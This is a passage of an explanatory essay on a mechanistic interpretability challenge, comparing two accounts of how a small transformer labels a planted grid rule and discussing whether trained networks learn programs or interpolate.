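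The analyst reports that the network makes no mistakes in the 43 one-color rows (38% of the grid), so all its mistakes are in the 70 rows that have a switch. The network also tends to make more mistakes in rows with two switches than in rows with one. Both patterns are what we would expect if placing the switches is the hard part.

The 174 mistakes come to about 1.9 per switch. Part of this is unavoidable, because of the two or so unseen pairs beside each switch. The first pair on a given side is unseen with probability 1/2, the first two with probability 1/4, and so on. The expected number of unseen pairs between the switch and the nearest training pair on that side is

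1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

The same holds on the other side, and the training data do not determine where in the gap the label changes. In row 62, only y = 69 and y = 70 have label 1. If both are in the unseen half, which happens one time in four, the row's training labels are all 0, as they would be in a row of zeros.

Missing labels alone would not produce 174 mistakes, however. A learner that knew the pattern of each row and put every switch in the middle of its gap would mislabel roughly 60 pairs over the whole grid, or about two-thirds of a pair per switch on average. None of them would be training pairs. The network makes almost three times as many mistakes, some of them apparently on training pairs, so it places its switches less precisely than its training data allow.

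The likely reason is that neighboring rows have different cutoffs. If a boundary were a vertical line, every row would switch at the same y, and the network could learn one cutoff from thousands of training pairs. On the curve for a, the cutoff jumps from 77.5 in row 42 to 85.5 in row 43 and 93.5 in row 44, so one row's cutoff is little help in predicting the next. The curve for b is flatter. Its cutoffs for rows with r = 5 or 6 drift from 61.5 in row 41 to 78.5 in row 103, so the network could use one shared cutoff that is roughly right for all of them.

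According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2*, the network learned one stretch of a curve, apparently the curve for b, so poorly that it looks more like a vertical line. A vertical line would mean the same cutoff for every row in that stretch. For the fifteen rows from 41 to 103 with r = 5 or 6, the best single cutoff mislabels 62 pairs, equal to more than a third of the network's 174 mistakes. The network probably does better than that, since it can adjust each row a little, but even a slightly straightened curve could account for many of its mistakes.

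Another measurement supports this. The analyst trained a simple classifier to recover the two input numbers from the network's internal state after attention. It recovered x every time but y only 78% of the time. If the state often doesn't separate a y from its neighbors, the network can still apply the right row pattern but will put some switches a column or two off. The exact figures may deserve some caution because the perfect score for x surprised the analyst, although they had not found an error in the code.

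Curvature may therefore matter less than Casper's description suggests. The edges of the bars run between rows, so the label never switches at them within a row. Of the 90 switches that do occur within rows, 74 are on curved edges and the other 16 are on the diagonal, where the cutoff moves by exactly one column per row. If mistakes depended only on the number of switches, about 31 of the 174 would fall beside the diagonal. According to Casper's hint, all of them are near the curves, which would mean that far fewer than 31 are beside the diagonal. Anyone with the released network could count them. A number near 31 would show that any boundary crossing the rows causes mistakes, while a number near zero would suggest that the network handles a cutoff that moves at a steady rate but makes mistakes when the rate changes.

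## A second explanation of the same transformer

Casper's retrospective had concluded that the transformer labels points by interpolating from nearby ones. The independent analyst Rick Goldstein disputed this. Goldstein (2023) sketched a different mechanism in *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis* at an Apart Research hackathon on 14–16 July. He gave the full analysis in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, posted by 24 August. It took him about a month of focused work on a research grant, after an earlier attempt of a few days had failed.

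The planted program was public by then, so Goldstein could look for traces of a rule he already knew. He drew the program's three boundary curves on his plots and marked each row with its true pattern. This made structure much easier to find, but it also increased the risk of reading a planted curve into a noisy plot.

### Six row patterns from four parts

Goldstein starts from the six row patterns that the planted rule produces. A program that stored each row's pattern and cutoffs would reproduce the true labels without using any of the planted equations.

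He argues that the network approximates this by adding up four kinds of contribution to the logit difference. Each has a typical neuron in the MLP.

| Part | Effect on the logit difference | Typical neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Right-1 | Raises it to the right of some cutoff | 632 |
| All-1 | Raises it along the whole row | 78 |
| Left-0 | Lowers it to the left of some cutoff | 397 |
| Right-0 | Lowers it to the right of some cutoff | 877 |

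These parts are enough to build all six patterns.

| Row pattern | One way to build it |
|---|---|
| All 1 | all-1 |
| All 0 | left-0 + right-0 |
| 0, then 1 | left-0 + right-1 |
| 1, then 0 | all-1 + 2 × right-0 |
| 0, then 1, then 0 | all-1 + 2 × left-0 + 2 × right-0 |
| 1, then 0, then 1 | all-1 + 2 × right-0 + 2 × right-1, with right-1 starting later |

Row 19, for example, has label 1 up to y = 3, label 0 from 4 to 51, and label 1 again from 52. Suppose all-1 adds 1 everywhere, right-0 subtracts 2 where y ≥ 4, and right-1 adds 2 where y ≥ 52. The total is +1, −1 and +1 in the three stretches, which gives the correct labels.

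The neurons' actual contributions are ramps instead of steps. A neuron's activation grows with the distance from its cutoff, so the total is large at the edges of the grid and close to zero near where the label switches. Small errors in the ramps therefore change labels mainly near those boundaries.

### Four neurons out of 1,024

To measure what a single neuron does to the label, Goldstein multiplied its activation by its effect on the logit difference:

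contribution of neuron i = aᵢ · ((u₁ − u₀) · wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the vector that neuron i adds to the residual stream, and u₁ and u₀ are the unembedding vectors for the two answers. He added the contributions of neurons 877, 397, 632 and 78, ignored the rest of the network, and predicted label 1 wherever the total was positive. His predictions match the full model's labels on 98.7% of pairs, about as often as the planted program does.

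The four neurons partly correct one another. In some rows the left-0 neuron pushes too far toward 0, reaching the wrong curve, and the right-1 neuron roughly cancels the excess. The four neurons do worst on the 20 rows with two switches, which Goldstein calls "quite a mess". They mislabel about 166 pairs in total. If all of these were in the 20 rows, the error rate there would be about 7%.

Goldstein says that he chose the four neurons deliberately, from about 45 billion possible sets of four among 1,024. Selecting from that many sets could not produce a 98.7% match using neurons unrelated to the labels, because the choice supplies only about 35 bits and there are 12,769 labels to match. But the neurons come from a network that already computes the labels, so many of them match parts of the grid, and some of the billions of sets will contain neurons whose errors happen to cancel. The result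 therefore shows that four neurons carry enough information to give the labels, but the network may rely on many others as well.

In a different discussion, Casper, posting as scasper, made the related point that a subnetwork may not do in context what it seems to do in isolation. Here the full model also adds the residual stream that bypasses the MLP, the MLP's output bias and 1,020 other neurons. Goldstein acknowledges that the comparison is not quite like for like.

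His better evidence is that the four neurons are typical. He took every neuron whose contribution exceeds 0.5 somewhere on the grid and grouped those that look alike. Four of the groups match the four parts, and each contains many neurons. A fifth, small group pushes toward 1 on the left. It puzzled him because its neurons look much like the ones that push toward 0 there, but with the opposite sign.

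The groups could be tested with an ablation like the one on the image network. Switching off all the right-0 neurons should change labels only from 0 to 1, and mainly on the right side of rows that end in 0. Goldstein does not report this test. Removing only the four chosen neurons would test whether the other neurons in each group have the same function. If they do, the labels would barely change.

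### Each neuron as a filter

Goldstein then traced the neurons back to x and y. With attention fixed at its average, the total that a neuron receives before its ReLU is a sum:

total for neuron i = pᵢ(x) + qᵢ(y) + constant

The neuron is active when this total is above zero. This is a filter like Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's α and β, with one list of numbers for x and one for y. They read their filters from directions in the state before the MLP, while Goldstein read his from the input weights of single neurons.

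The lists for x look chaotic until the rows are sorted by their true pattern, but the values do separate the patterns, at least for neurons 877 and 78. For neuron 877 (right-0), rows that change from 1 to 0 at the diagonal have some of the highest values, while rows that change from 0 to 1 at one of the curves have negative values, which help keep the neuron off. For neuron 78 (all-1), the all-1 rows have positive values and the all-0 rows have negative ones.

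The y lists show where in a row each neuron turns on. Their values roughly rise with y for neurons 877 and 632, which act on the right, and roughly fall for neuron 397, which acts on the left. Neuron 78 acts on the whole row, and its y values are small with no clear trend.

Goldstein also tested whether the two lists fit together along a planted boundary. On the diagonal x + y = 133, the cutoff falls as x grows, so a right-0 neuron that follows the diagonal has to turn on earlier in later rows, and its x list must rise with x. Neuron 877's list does roughly rise over the relevant rows. When Goldstein added the matching y value, p(x) + q(133 − x), the sums were flatter than the x values alone. He repeated the test with neuron 632 and the curve for condition a (x² < 200√y), and the line was again flatter, though only very roughly.

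The flat line mostly shows that neuron 877 switches in about the right place, so it is weaker evidence for a learned equation than it appears. In the planted program, the diagonal is the only switch in just eleven rows (72, 77, 80, 87, 92, 97, 98, 105, 106, 107 and 108), so the line rests on few points. Any filter that turns on at the right column in those rows would also produce nearly flat sums. If the neuron is off at y = 132 − x and on at y = 133 − x, the sum at the boundary must lie within one step of its threshold in every row.

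Goldstein noticed that the sums looked even flatter with 134 instead of 133 and worried about an off-by-one error. If the y list rose in equal steps, moving every point by one column would add the same constant to each sum and leave them equally flat. The improvement therefore comes from uneven steps in the list, a sign of how rough the fit is.

### Whether attention carries information about y

The two explanations differ most clearly about attention. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expected nothing interesting there and described the variation in the attention weights as "basically random noise the model has learned". Goldstein repeated their experiment of fixing every head at its average, got the same 92.9% agreement with the full model, and then let individual heads vary again.

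| Heads allowed to vary | Agreement with the full model | Labels changed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 907 |
| 3 or 6 | 92.9% | 907 |
| 0, 1 or 5 | 93.0% | 894 |
| 7 | 93.3% | 856 |
| 4 | 95.4% | 587 |
| 2 | 97.1% | 370 |
| 2 and 4 together | 98.9% | 140 |
| All | 100% | 0 |

Heads 2 and 4 account for about 85% of the labels that change when all the heads are fixed. In these two heads, the attention score tends to rise with the size of the number, while the scores of the other heads are more jagged. The part of the score that comes from position favors x over y in seven of the eight heads, by more than 11 in heads 0, 1 and 5. Head 2 favors y by about 4.

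Goldstein's working hypothesis is that these heads, mostly head 2, carry a noisy value of y to the third position. His plot of the network's output has streaks that break up the rows when all the heads are fixed, and the rows become smoother when heads 2 and 4 are left free.

An attention weight that rises with y could carry such a signal even if neighboring numbers had dissimilar embeddings. As y grows, the head would mix in more of one vector and less of another, so the mixture would roughly indicate the size of y. Fixing the weights would remove this signal and leave only a separate entry for each number.

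However, the table does not rule out the noise hypothesis. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had suggested that the rest of the network learned to correct for the variation. If the variation comes mostly from heads 2 and 4, letting those two vary would restore most of the labels whether the variation is useful or the network merely compensates for it.

Goldstein's other evidence comes from two classifiers, which recovered x from the state after attention every time but y only 78% of the time. A random guess would be right less than 1% of the time, so the state contains a lot of information about y. The perfect score for x may partly reflect overfitting. Each classifier has 129 × 113 = 14,577 parameters, more than the 12,769 pairs, so it could memorize many pairs if he trained and scored it on the same ones. The gap between x and y is more reliable than either score, because both classifiers had the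 same capacity to overfit.

Running the classifier on the state with fixed attention would help settle the dispute. If it recovered y less often than before, the varying weights would be adding information about y, but if it recovered y more often, the solvers' description of the variation as noise would be more plausible.

### A transformer with weights set by hand

At the hackathon, Goldstein built a small transformer without training to check whether a mechanism like his could do the whole task. Its residual stream has 30 numbers per position: 1 for y, 26 for x and 3 that mark the position. One attention head copies the numbers for x to the third position and another copies y. Twenty-four neurons then compare y with stored cutoffs, and two more handle the rows that are all 0 or all 1.

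In row 40, for example, the label changes from 0 to 1 between y = 64 and y = 65, so the embedding for x = 40 stores the cutoff 64.5. A neuron computes y − 64.5, which is −0.5 at y = 64 and +0.5 at y = 65, and ReLU keeps only the positive values.

The hypothesis did not account for rows with two switches. Row 16 has label 1 from y = 2 to y = 48. One neuron pushes toward 1 with strength y − 1.5, and another pushes toward 0 with strength y − 48.5. At y = 60 the strengths are 58.5 and 11.5, so the network would wrongly answer 1. Goldstein fixed this by multiplying the contribution of the outermost switch on each side by 100. The push toward 0 is then 1,150 at y = 60. At y = 49 it is 50 against 47.5, which is barely enough.

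The finished transformer gives the true label for all 12,769 pairs. Building it was a good test of whether the hypothesis was complete, since the problem with two switches could easily have gone unnoticed in a verbal description. The replica is much weaker evidence about how the trained network works. It agrees with the trained network on 98.6% of pairs, the same rate as the planted program, and makes none of the trained network's 174 mistakes. Goldstein took its cutoffs from the planted inequalities, so it could have succeeded whatever the trained network had learned.

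His recipe for the trained network weights some parts twice as heavily as others, while the replica needs some parts weighted 100 times as heavily. He also notes that the replica uses a left-1 part where the trained network seems to use all-1.

Goldstein compared the insides of the two networks by training a linear classifier to predict each network's own label from its state after attention. The classifier was right on 85.2% of pairs for the trained network and 75.5% for the replica. He then rearranged the replica so that every comparison subtracted y from a cutoff, and the score rose to 84.0%. Rearranging it this way should not change the labels, so networks with identical outputs can score quite differently on an internal measure. The experiment made him slightly less confident in his hypothesis.

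The linear classifier's score of 85.2% surprised him because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's PCA plot had separated the labels so clearly. But the plot shows that separating them takes two lines, and a linear classifier has only one flat boundary. The two-filter account predicts a score well below the 97.4% that two lines achieve.

In a last experiment, Goldstein added random noise to the replica's values of y, to imitate a network that has not quite learned to count. The replica's mistakes again appeared near the boundaries, but in one region they did not resemble the trained network's. He calls the comparison unscientific and the result mixed.

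### One description in two forms

The two accounts are closer than their wording suggests. In the two-filter account, a pair gets label 1 only if it passes both filters. Suppose g_β rises with y and g_α falls with y. Within one row, the β filter then rejects every pair left of some cutoff, and the α filter rejects every pair right of another. This gives three of Goldstein's four parts: a default label of 1, and a left-0 part and a right-0 part that can override it. The factor of 2 in his recipes makes a single rejection enough to give label 0.

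The solvers' plots support half of this. They reported that g_β is negative for low y and positive for high y, but did not describe the shape of g_α. The function g_α probably falls with y, at least roughly, because if it also rose, no row could end in 0 after a 1, and the filters would fit the grid badly.

The remaining part, right-1, matters most in the nine rows with the pattern 1, 0, 1, which two such filters cannot produce. In row 44, the clearest case, the true label is 1 up to y = 63, 0 from 64 to 93, and 1 from 94 on. The two filters must mislabel at least 19 pairs in this row. The picture in Casper's hint shows the network's own labels there. If the network labels most pairs from y = 94 on correctly, it needs something beyond two such filters. That could be the third PCA coordinate, which the solvers left out and which accounted for 2.2 percentage points in their scrubbing test.

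Right-1 also helps set the cutoff in rows that change from 0 to 1, where it balances left-0. The filter form still holds, because wherever the same neurons are active, the sum of their totals is again a number for x plus a number for y.

### What agreement and scrubbing can decide

The two directions match the full model's label on 97.4% of pairs and the four neurons on 98.7%. Their error rates are therefore 2.6% and 1.3%, so their predictions differ from each other on at least 1.3% of pairs (about 166) and at most 3.9% (about 500). Both accounts could get nearly all the labels right and still be wrong about how the network produces them.

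Agreement also ignores the length of an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judges whether it has fully understood the small trained models in its *AlgZoo* by surprise accounting, which adds the length of an explanation to the surprise that remains once someone has it. By a rough version of this measure, if the exceptions are scattered at random, listing them takes about 2,220 bits for the two directions and 1,280 for the four neurons. The four neurons therefore need about 940 fewer bits for exceptions, but they also need at least one extra filter, for right-1. That filter takes about 1,380 bits if its y list is jagged, and about 770 if the list simply rises with y. Goldstein's account is therefore better only if the network has learned the order of the y values well, and he found only rough trends.

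Causal scrubbing does not separate the accounts either. It tests which differences between inputs an explanation can safely ignore, so two explanations that ignore nearly the same differences will pass together. The two-filter account passed, keeping 94.1% of the full model's labels when Heimersheim and Hobbhahn made every swap it allows. Goldstein points out that if his mechanism is right and the two-filter account is wrong, scrubbing failed as a check. But his account would predict the same result if each of his four neurons reads the state along a direction close to the plane of α and β. Anyone with the network could check this by measuring how much of each neuron's input comes from the first two PCA coordinates.

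The solvers' test also started from the state after attention, and the accounts conflict over how the network produces that state. Goldstein did not apply scrubbing to his own mechanism.

### Interventions that would separate them

Swapping head 2's attention weights between two pairs in the same row would test the noise hypothesis. For example, a researcher could run the network on (30, 15), which has label 0, using head 2's weights from (30, 60), which has label 1, and keep everything else fixed. If the weights encode the size of y, such swaps should move labels toward 1 in this row, and the reverse swaps should move them toward 0. If the variation is noise that the network has learned to correct for, the swaps may still change labels near a threshold, but in no consistent direction.

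Another test is to train a new transformer with constant attention from the start. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn predicted that it would do almost as well as the original. A clearly lower accuracy would count against their prediction. A similar accuracy would show that the task doesn't require varying attention, although the original network could still use it.

For the MLP, if the third PCA coordinate carries the right-1 part, replacing it with values from other pairs should change labels mostly in the nine 1, 0, 1 rows. Switching off the right-1 neurons would test Goldstein's account but not the two-filter account, which doesn't describe what individual neurons do.

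### Goldstein's doubts and Casper's response

Goldstein writes that he cannot be certain his explanation is even partially correct, and that "There's no solution manual" for this kind of research. At first he thought the earlier solution missed some things and might be mostly wrong. In the comments he still suspects that it is partly wrong, but calls this harder to defend and probably a minority opinion. He had hoped the lists would rise or fall cleanly enough to give the cutoffs without appeal to interpolation, but they were rougher than that. He suggests training the network for longer, or on all the pairs, to see whether the lists become smoother. Smoother lists would show where training was heading, though the network Casper released would still have the rough ones.

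Casper replied to Goldstein that he found the case for the row structure compelling and thought it came closer to explaining why the mistakes are concentrated near the curves. He described the two projects as fairly different accounts of the same process and called their differences an interesting case study, but he didn't say which account he thought was right.

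## What the results show about reading rules from weights

The two accounts of the transformer differ on attention and on how many parts the mechanism has, but neither includes the planted program. Nobody found a component that raises x to the power 1.5 or takes the remainder after dividing by 8. Casper drew a general lesson from this about what researchers can expect to find inside trained networks.

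### Casper's verdicts and his argument

Casper called the image puzzle a clear win for mechanistic interpretability and also counted it as a win for causal scrubbing. The network had developed a coherent solution that a person could explain, although nobody had chosen the task for that reason. He saw reasons for both optimism and pessimism in the transformer result. He wrote that he could have withheld the win because one of the puzzle's main points was to show how hard the program is to recover. He thought this would have been wrong after such a thorough solution, so he declared the puzzle solved "with an asterisk".

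The asterisk comes from the difference between program induction and interpolation. A network that does program induction learns a compact general procedure from its examples, while a network that interpolates labels a new point from the labels of nearby training points. In row 30, the true label switches from 0 to 1 between y = 20 and y = 21. A network that had induced the program would get this from the condition 30² < 200√y. A network that interpolates might have seen a 0 at y = 18 and a 1 at y = 22, and would put the switch somewhere between them. Both would label nearly the whole row correctly, so their accuracies would barely differ.

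Casper's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Much of the optimism about mechanistic interpretability assumes that trained networks do program induction, so that a patient researcher can recover the program.
2. The transformer labels more than 97% of unseen pairs correctly, yet it seems to interpolate.
3. Good performance on new inputs is therefore no guarantee that the weights contain a program, and many networks may have no rule to read.
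4. Even an excellent understanding of such a network may not give anyone useful knowledge of the subject its training data came from.

He concluded that attempts to thoroughly understand larger networks would make very limited progress and would not scale well on tasks that weren't chosen for convenience. He thought such work seemed more promising than this because researchers tend to choose tasks with clean solutions.

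The first premise accurately describes part of the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as pseudocode. Casper, posting as scasper, went further and wrote that mechanistic interpretability *means* program synthesis, program induction or translation between programming languages. Another commenter thought this was possible but far from obvious.

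A complete specification doesn't have to be short, though. Evan Hubinger reports in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) that Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, thinks of the work as reverse compilation, which would turn a network into code that people can understand. Olah accepted that this code might be as long as the Linux kernel. By this standard, the two filters are already code, since they consist of four lists of numbers and an AND. The transformer is evidence against the hope of finding the short program behind the labels, but it's much weaker evidence against Olah's hope, because the solvers translated most of the network into something a person can follow.

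### Microscope AI

Casper added that the result dampens optimism about "microscope AI". Hubinger describes this proposal in the same post, but warns that he is giving his own interpretation of Olah's views. Researchers would train a model only to predict data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and then decide for themselves how to use that knowledge. Most plans for advanced AI instead involve agents, which can do harm by taking the wrong actions in the world. Olah's example, as Hubinger reports it, is Google Translate. People normally use it for its output, but a microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge the system has learned. Olah credits Nick Cammarata with the term, and says that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen deeply influenced the idea.

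The proposal depends on Olah's claim in an earlier essay that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". Casper's puzzles allow a small test of this claim, because he knew the rule behind the data and the solvers did not.

The result on the image network supports the claim that a labeling rule can be recovered from a trained network. Casper had provided the template image as a hint, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn studied the last hidden layer to find how the network uses it. The network compares each image with the template and gives label 0 to images whose similarity to it falls in a middle range. Both the comparison and the middle range match how Casper labeled the data.

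Reading the weights worked only partly on the transformer. Going by the published figures, the two filters agree with the true labels on between 90% and 93% of pairs, so a person who knew only the filters would know a lot about which pairs have label 1. They would not know why, and they could not predict labels beyond the grid. For example, row 114 is outside the network's range, but its labels can be worked out from the program in a minute. Since 114^1.5 is about 1,217.2 and 1,217 = 8 × 152 + 1, the remainder is 1. The label is then 1 only where y is both below 19 and above 80, which is impossible, so the whole row is 0. The filters can't be used here because their lists have no entry for x = 114. A scientist who hoped to learn a law from a network would want to be able to extend it in this way.

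This should dampen optimism most for people who expected a lot from microscopes. According to Hubinger, Olah listed four ways interpretability could help with safety and put microscopes last. Olah also agreed that they were unlikely to compete with agents. His first hope was auditing, in which researchers inspect a trained model for dangerous behavior before releasing it. An auditor needs to know what the model does, and a model that interpolates still has definite behavior, so the fourth premise has little bearing on auditing. However, an account that mislabels 8.5% of inputs would not be good enough for an auditor either.

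### The solvers' and Goldstein's replies

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not consider the missing program a loss, because they had wanted to understand the model and did not expect the program to improve their predictions of it. Casper agreed that it was no loss in general but still called it a limitation. Part of this disagreement is about who the explanation is for. A scientist would want the program and treat the 174 pairs that the network labels differently as noise. An auditor of the transformer would care most about those pairs. Comparing the two sets of labels finds them, but the program can't explain why the network gets them wrong.

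Goldstein's view challenges the second premise because it allows the network to follow a coherent algorithm while interpolating only the cutoffs in each row. Many ordinary programs similarly combine a short routine with a long table. A tax calculator applies the same few steps to every income but looks up the tax rates, which can't be derived from those steps. If Goldstein is right, the transformer has learned a general routine and stored the cutoffs for each row, and a researcher could read both from the weights without finding Casper's formula.

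He also suspected that with more time and data the network's lists of numbers for x and y would become smooth and "fit together like puzzle pieces" to give the planted inequalities. The modular-addition network is a precedent, since it found its general method late in training, but it did badly on unseen examples until then. Casper's transformer already gets about 97.5% of unseen examples right, so it has much less to gain from a new method.

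Even from perfectly smooth lists, a researcher could recover the curve but not the expression that Casper typed. The planted condition x² < 200√y gives exactly the same labels as x⁴ / 40,000 < y, and a network could store either version, or any other that applies the same increasing function to both sides. The curve would be enough for most purposes, including extending the rule to new rows, because a researcher could fit a formula to it.

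Withholding a whole block of the grid that a curve passes through would be a better test than longer training. Rows 23 to 34 all switch from 0 to 1 on the same curve, near y = 7 in row 23 and near y = 33 in row 34. If the training data left out the columns around the switch in rows 24 to 33, a network that joined the two ends with a straight line would put the switch in row 28 near y = 19, while the formula puts it between 15 and 16. A network that had learned the shape of the curve from the rest of the grid should come closer to the formula.

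### Does theory favor interpolation?

Casper cites two kinds of support for the view that networks in general don't do program induction. The empirical support is the difficulty that interpretability researchers have had. This is suggestive, but they would also have difficulty if the networks contained very long programs.

The other is the theory of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes extremely wide networks. In the limit of infinite width, and under the theory's assumptions about how training starts, the internal features hardly change during training. The network's prediction then reduces to a weighted sum over the training examples:

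prediction for x = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here K measures how similar the new input x is to training input xᵢ, and the weights αᵢ depend on the training labels. The architecture determines K, which stays fixed throughout training. This is pure interpolation, since the network only compares new inputs with training inputs.

The theory fits Casper's own transformer badly. Each number starts out as a random vector, so before training 20 is no more similar to 21 than it is to 90. With a fixed K, a pair would resemble only those training pairs that share a number with it, and the prediction would be roughly a term for x plus a term for y. Such a sum acts as a single filter that ranks the columns in the same order in every row, so it could not handle both the 36 rows that go from 0 to 1 and the 14 that go from 1 to 0. The trained network handles most of both, so it must have learned that neighboring columns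 behave alike. If it interpolates, it uses similarities it learned during training, and a theory of fixed similarities cannot predict what else a network might learn.

### Modular addition, where interpolation fails

Nanda and colleagues published the best-known example of a network with a clean algorithm in January 2023, a month before Casper's puzzles. Their one-layer transformer learned to add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies w, each a multiple of 2π/113. It then combines the two numbers with the school identities for sums of angles:

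cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder, and adding the scores for several frequencies widens the gap between the correct answer's score and the others.

Casper wrote that if networks interpolate, researchers should not be looking for this kind of thing. But a difference between the two tasks could explain why one network found an algorithm and the other didn't. In modular addition, moving one column to the right always changes the answer, so a network gains nothing by interpolating between neighboring numbers. In Casper's grid, the true label differs in only 90 of the 113 × 112 = 12,656 pairs of side-by-side cells. Copying the neighbor's label is therefore right 99.3% of the time, and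 a network can do very well by interpolating.

The size of the task also affects whether a network learns a formula or a table. The strangest line of the planted program computes the remainder of x^1.5 after dividing by 8, which takes one of eight values for each of the 113 possible x. A table of these remainders needs 113 × 3 = 339 bits. The line of code is 26 characters long, or 208 bits at 8 bits per character, so the code is not much shorter than the table, and the transformer's embedding already provides a table. If x could be any number up to a million, the table would need about 3 million bits, while the line of code would stay the same length. A network with limited capacity would then be under strong pressure to learn the formula, though it might fail to.

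Other work from 2024 on small networks also found a mixture. In *Opening the AI black box*, Eric Michaud and colleagues built a method that automatically extracts programs from small recurrent networks. It solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, according to IAIFI, an institute for AI and fundamental interactions that collaborated with MIT on the work. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence, which probably favors short repeated procedures over tables. The other 30 tasks are ambiguous because the method could have missed a program that was there. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (2024) studied a transformer that decides whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of two-part conditions. The problems were small enough that checking every choice is feasible and the network has room to encode the check. The researchers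 could interpret the first layer from its attention patterns, but these were not enough for the second layer, so they fitted decision trees to it.

Casper's rule was deliberately awkward and modular addition is unusually tidy, so neither is representative of the tasks people care about. Together they suggest that a network's solution depends on which solutions are easy for it to implement, given the task, the size of the input range and the architecture. This supports the modest form of Casper's third premise, that good generalization doesn't guarantee a program, but it doesn't show how often large networks contain one.

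### Ordinary digit recognition

Small image networks can be hard to understand, even though the image puzzle was solved. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Adam Jermyn and colleagues report on simple networks that they trained to recognize the MNIST digits themselves. They knew of no mechanistic account of how even very simple networks do this. A network with no hidden layer is fairly easy to understand, since each pixel counts for or against each digit, but when they added a hidden layer, the neurons looked inscrutable. They ask readers to treat these results as preliminary.

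They tried dictionary learning on networks with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. This method rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a long learned list. The features often made sense, and several corresponded to different ways of drawing the same digit, as if the network compared each image with a set of templates. The features also pushed the output toward the right digits.

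However, the researchers couldn't show that these features were the network's real units and not just clusters of similar images. The error didn't fall quickly and then level off as they added features, as they had hoped. That pattern would have indicated a natural number of features. To get the error low, they needed either many features active at once or a list of features about as long as the dataset. A list with one feature per training image would be close to a record of the training data, so this result is at least compatible with interpolation. The researchers offer other explanations, including that networks pack several features into each neuron or that small networks lack crisp concepts.

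Casper's image network looks simple compared with these. His rule depends on one template and is nearly a single weighted sum of pixels, so the hidden layer had to encode little more than one number. An ordinary digit classifier has to separate ten classes, each with many shapes.

The comparison isn't fully controlled, since Casper's network is convolutional and Anthropic's are not. The two groups also set different standards. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained one layer of their network but not the convolutional blocks, so the image puzzle is still partly open if a solution must fully explain how pixels become labels. The template rule seems to have made the puzzle much easier, and it seems we can learn little from a clear success on it about image networks that learned from natural labels.

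### General algorithms or local heuristics in language models

Since 2025, researchers have argued over a similar question about language models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared three architectures, using 73 snapshots from each of six training runs per architecture (1,314 in all). Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities the models gave to words in the test data: a word's overall frequency, its frequency given the few words before it (its n-gram probability), and its similarity in meaning to the context.

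This is strong evidence that simple heuristics account for much of what language models do, but the remaining 2% of variance could include the cases where a general procedure matters most. On Casper's grid, a predictor can score 99.3% by copying neighbors without implementing the program. The heuristics are also simple to state but not to compute. N-gram probabilities require an enormous table of counts, so a model that relied on them would be more like the transformer with its stored rows than like a short program.

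By contrast, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), part of a debate about language models and linguistics, argues that today's models do not rely purely on shallow heuristics. It accepts that earlier models often relied on heuristics that could go wrong. Its best example is turning statements into questions. For "The boy who is sleeping can swim", a rule based on word order would move the first auxiliary verb and produce "Is the boy who sleeping can swim?". A rule based on sentence structure would move the main verb's auxiliary and produce "Can the boy who is sleeping swim?". Researchers found in 2018 that recurrent networks trained on this task learned a rule based on word order. Work in 2025 showed that language models learned the structural rule from the same training data when given a different, more realistic training objective.

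If the training objective can change which rule a network learns from the same examples, then Casper's transformer, a single network trained in one way, can't show which rules those examples could produce. It would also be hard to explain why the objective makes such a difference if networks only interpolated between their training examples.

On arithmetic, *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) is closer to Casper. It interprets earlier evidence as showing that a network reproduced memorized sequences without mastering the logic of the operations, and it treats learning to execute algorithms as a largely unexplored problem. It proposes fine-tuning language models on problems broken into smaller steps, so here too the outcome depends on training. None of these three works reads a rule from a model's weights, so they give more direct evidence about what models do than about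 what a researcher would find inside them.

### What researchers now expect of full reverse engineering

Nanda, who had contributed to the prize money and had found the modular-addition algorithm, has since lowered his expectations. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, when he ran the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, he said he no longer saw a path to understanding advanced models deeply and reliably in time. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda now sees a good chance of moderately useful results, in which researchers pick up most of the concepts a model is using most of the time. He also said that interpreting small algorithmic tasks is no longer very productive.

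His reasons differ from Casper's. He thinks models are too complicated to understand completely, not that they have nothing inside to understand. But one of his examples fits Casper's picture. He says language models largely store facts in something like a database in their early layers, so that "Eiffel Tower" retrieves a record that includes Paris. No formula gives the city from the name, so the best possible explanation of that part of the model would be a list.

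Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further than Nanda and recommend planning on the assumption that the mechanistic approach will fail. They say it is only an assumption that AI reasoning happens through specific processes that humans can grasp. They argue that if a paragraph could explain a model that fills terabytes, someone could probably replace the model with something far smaller. They also warn that a compressed explanation drops the edge cases, where the risks often are.

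Goldstein's hand-built replacement for Casper's transformer needs only 26 neurons instead of 1,024. The two filters fail mostly on pairs close to a threshold, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. But this is a toy task with a known short rule, and a large model might have no small replacement. Hendrycks prefers to study patterns across many neurons at once, an approach he has helped to develop, so he isn't a neutral judge of the alternatives.

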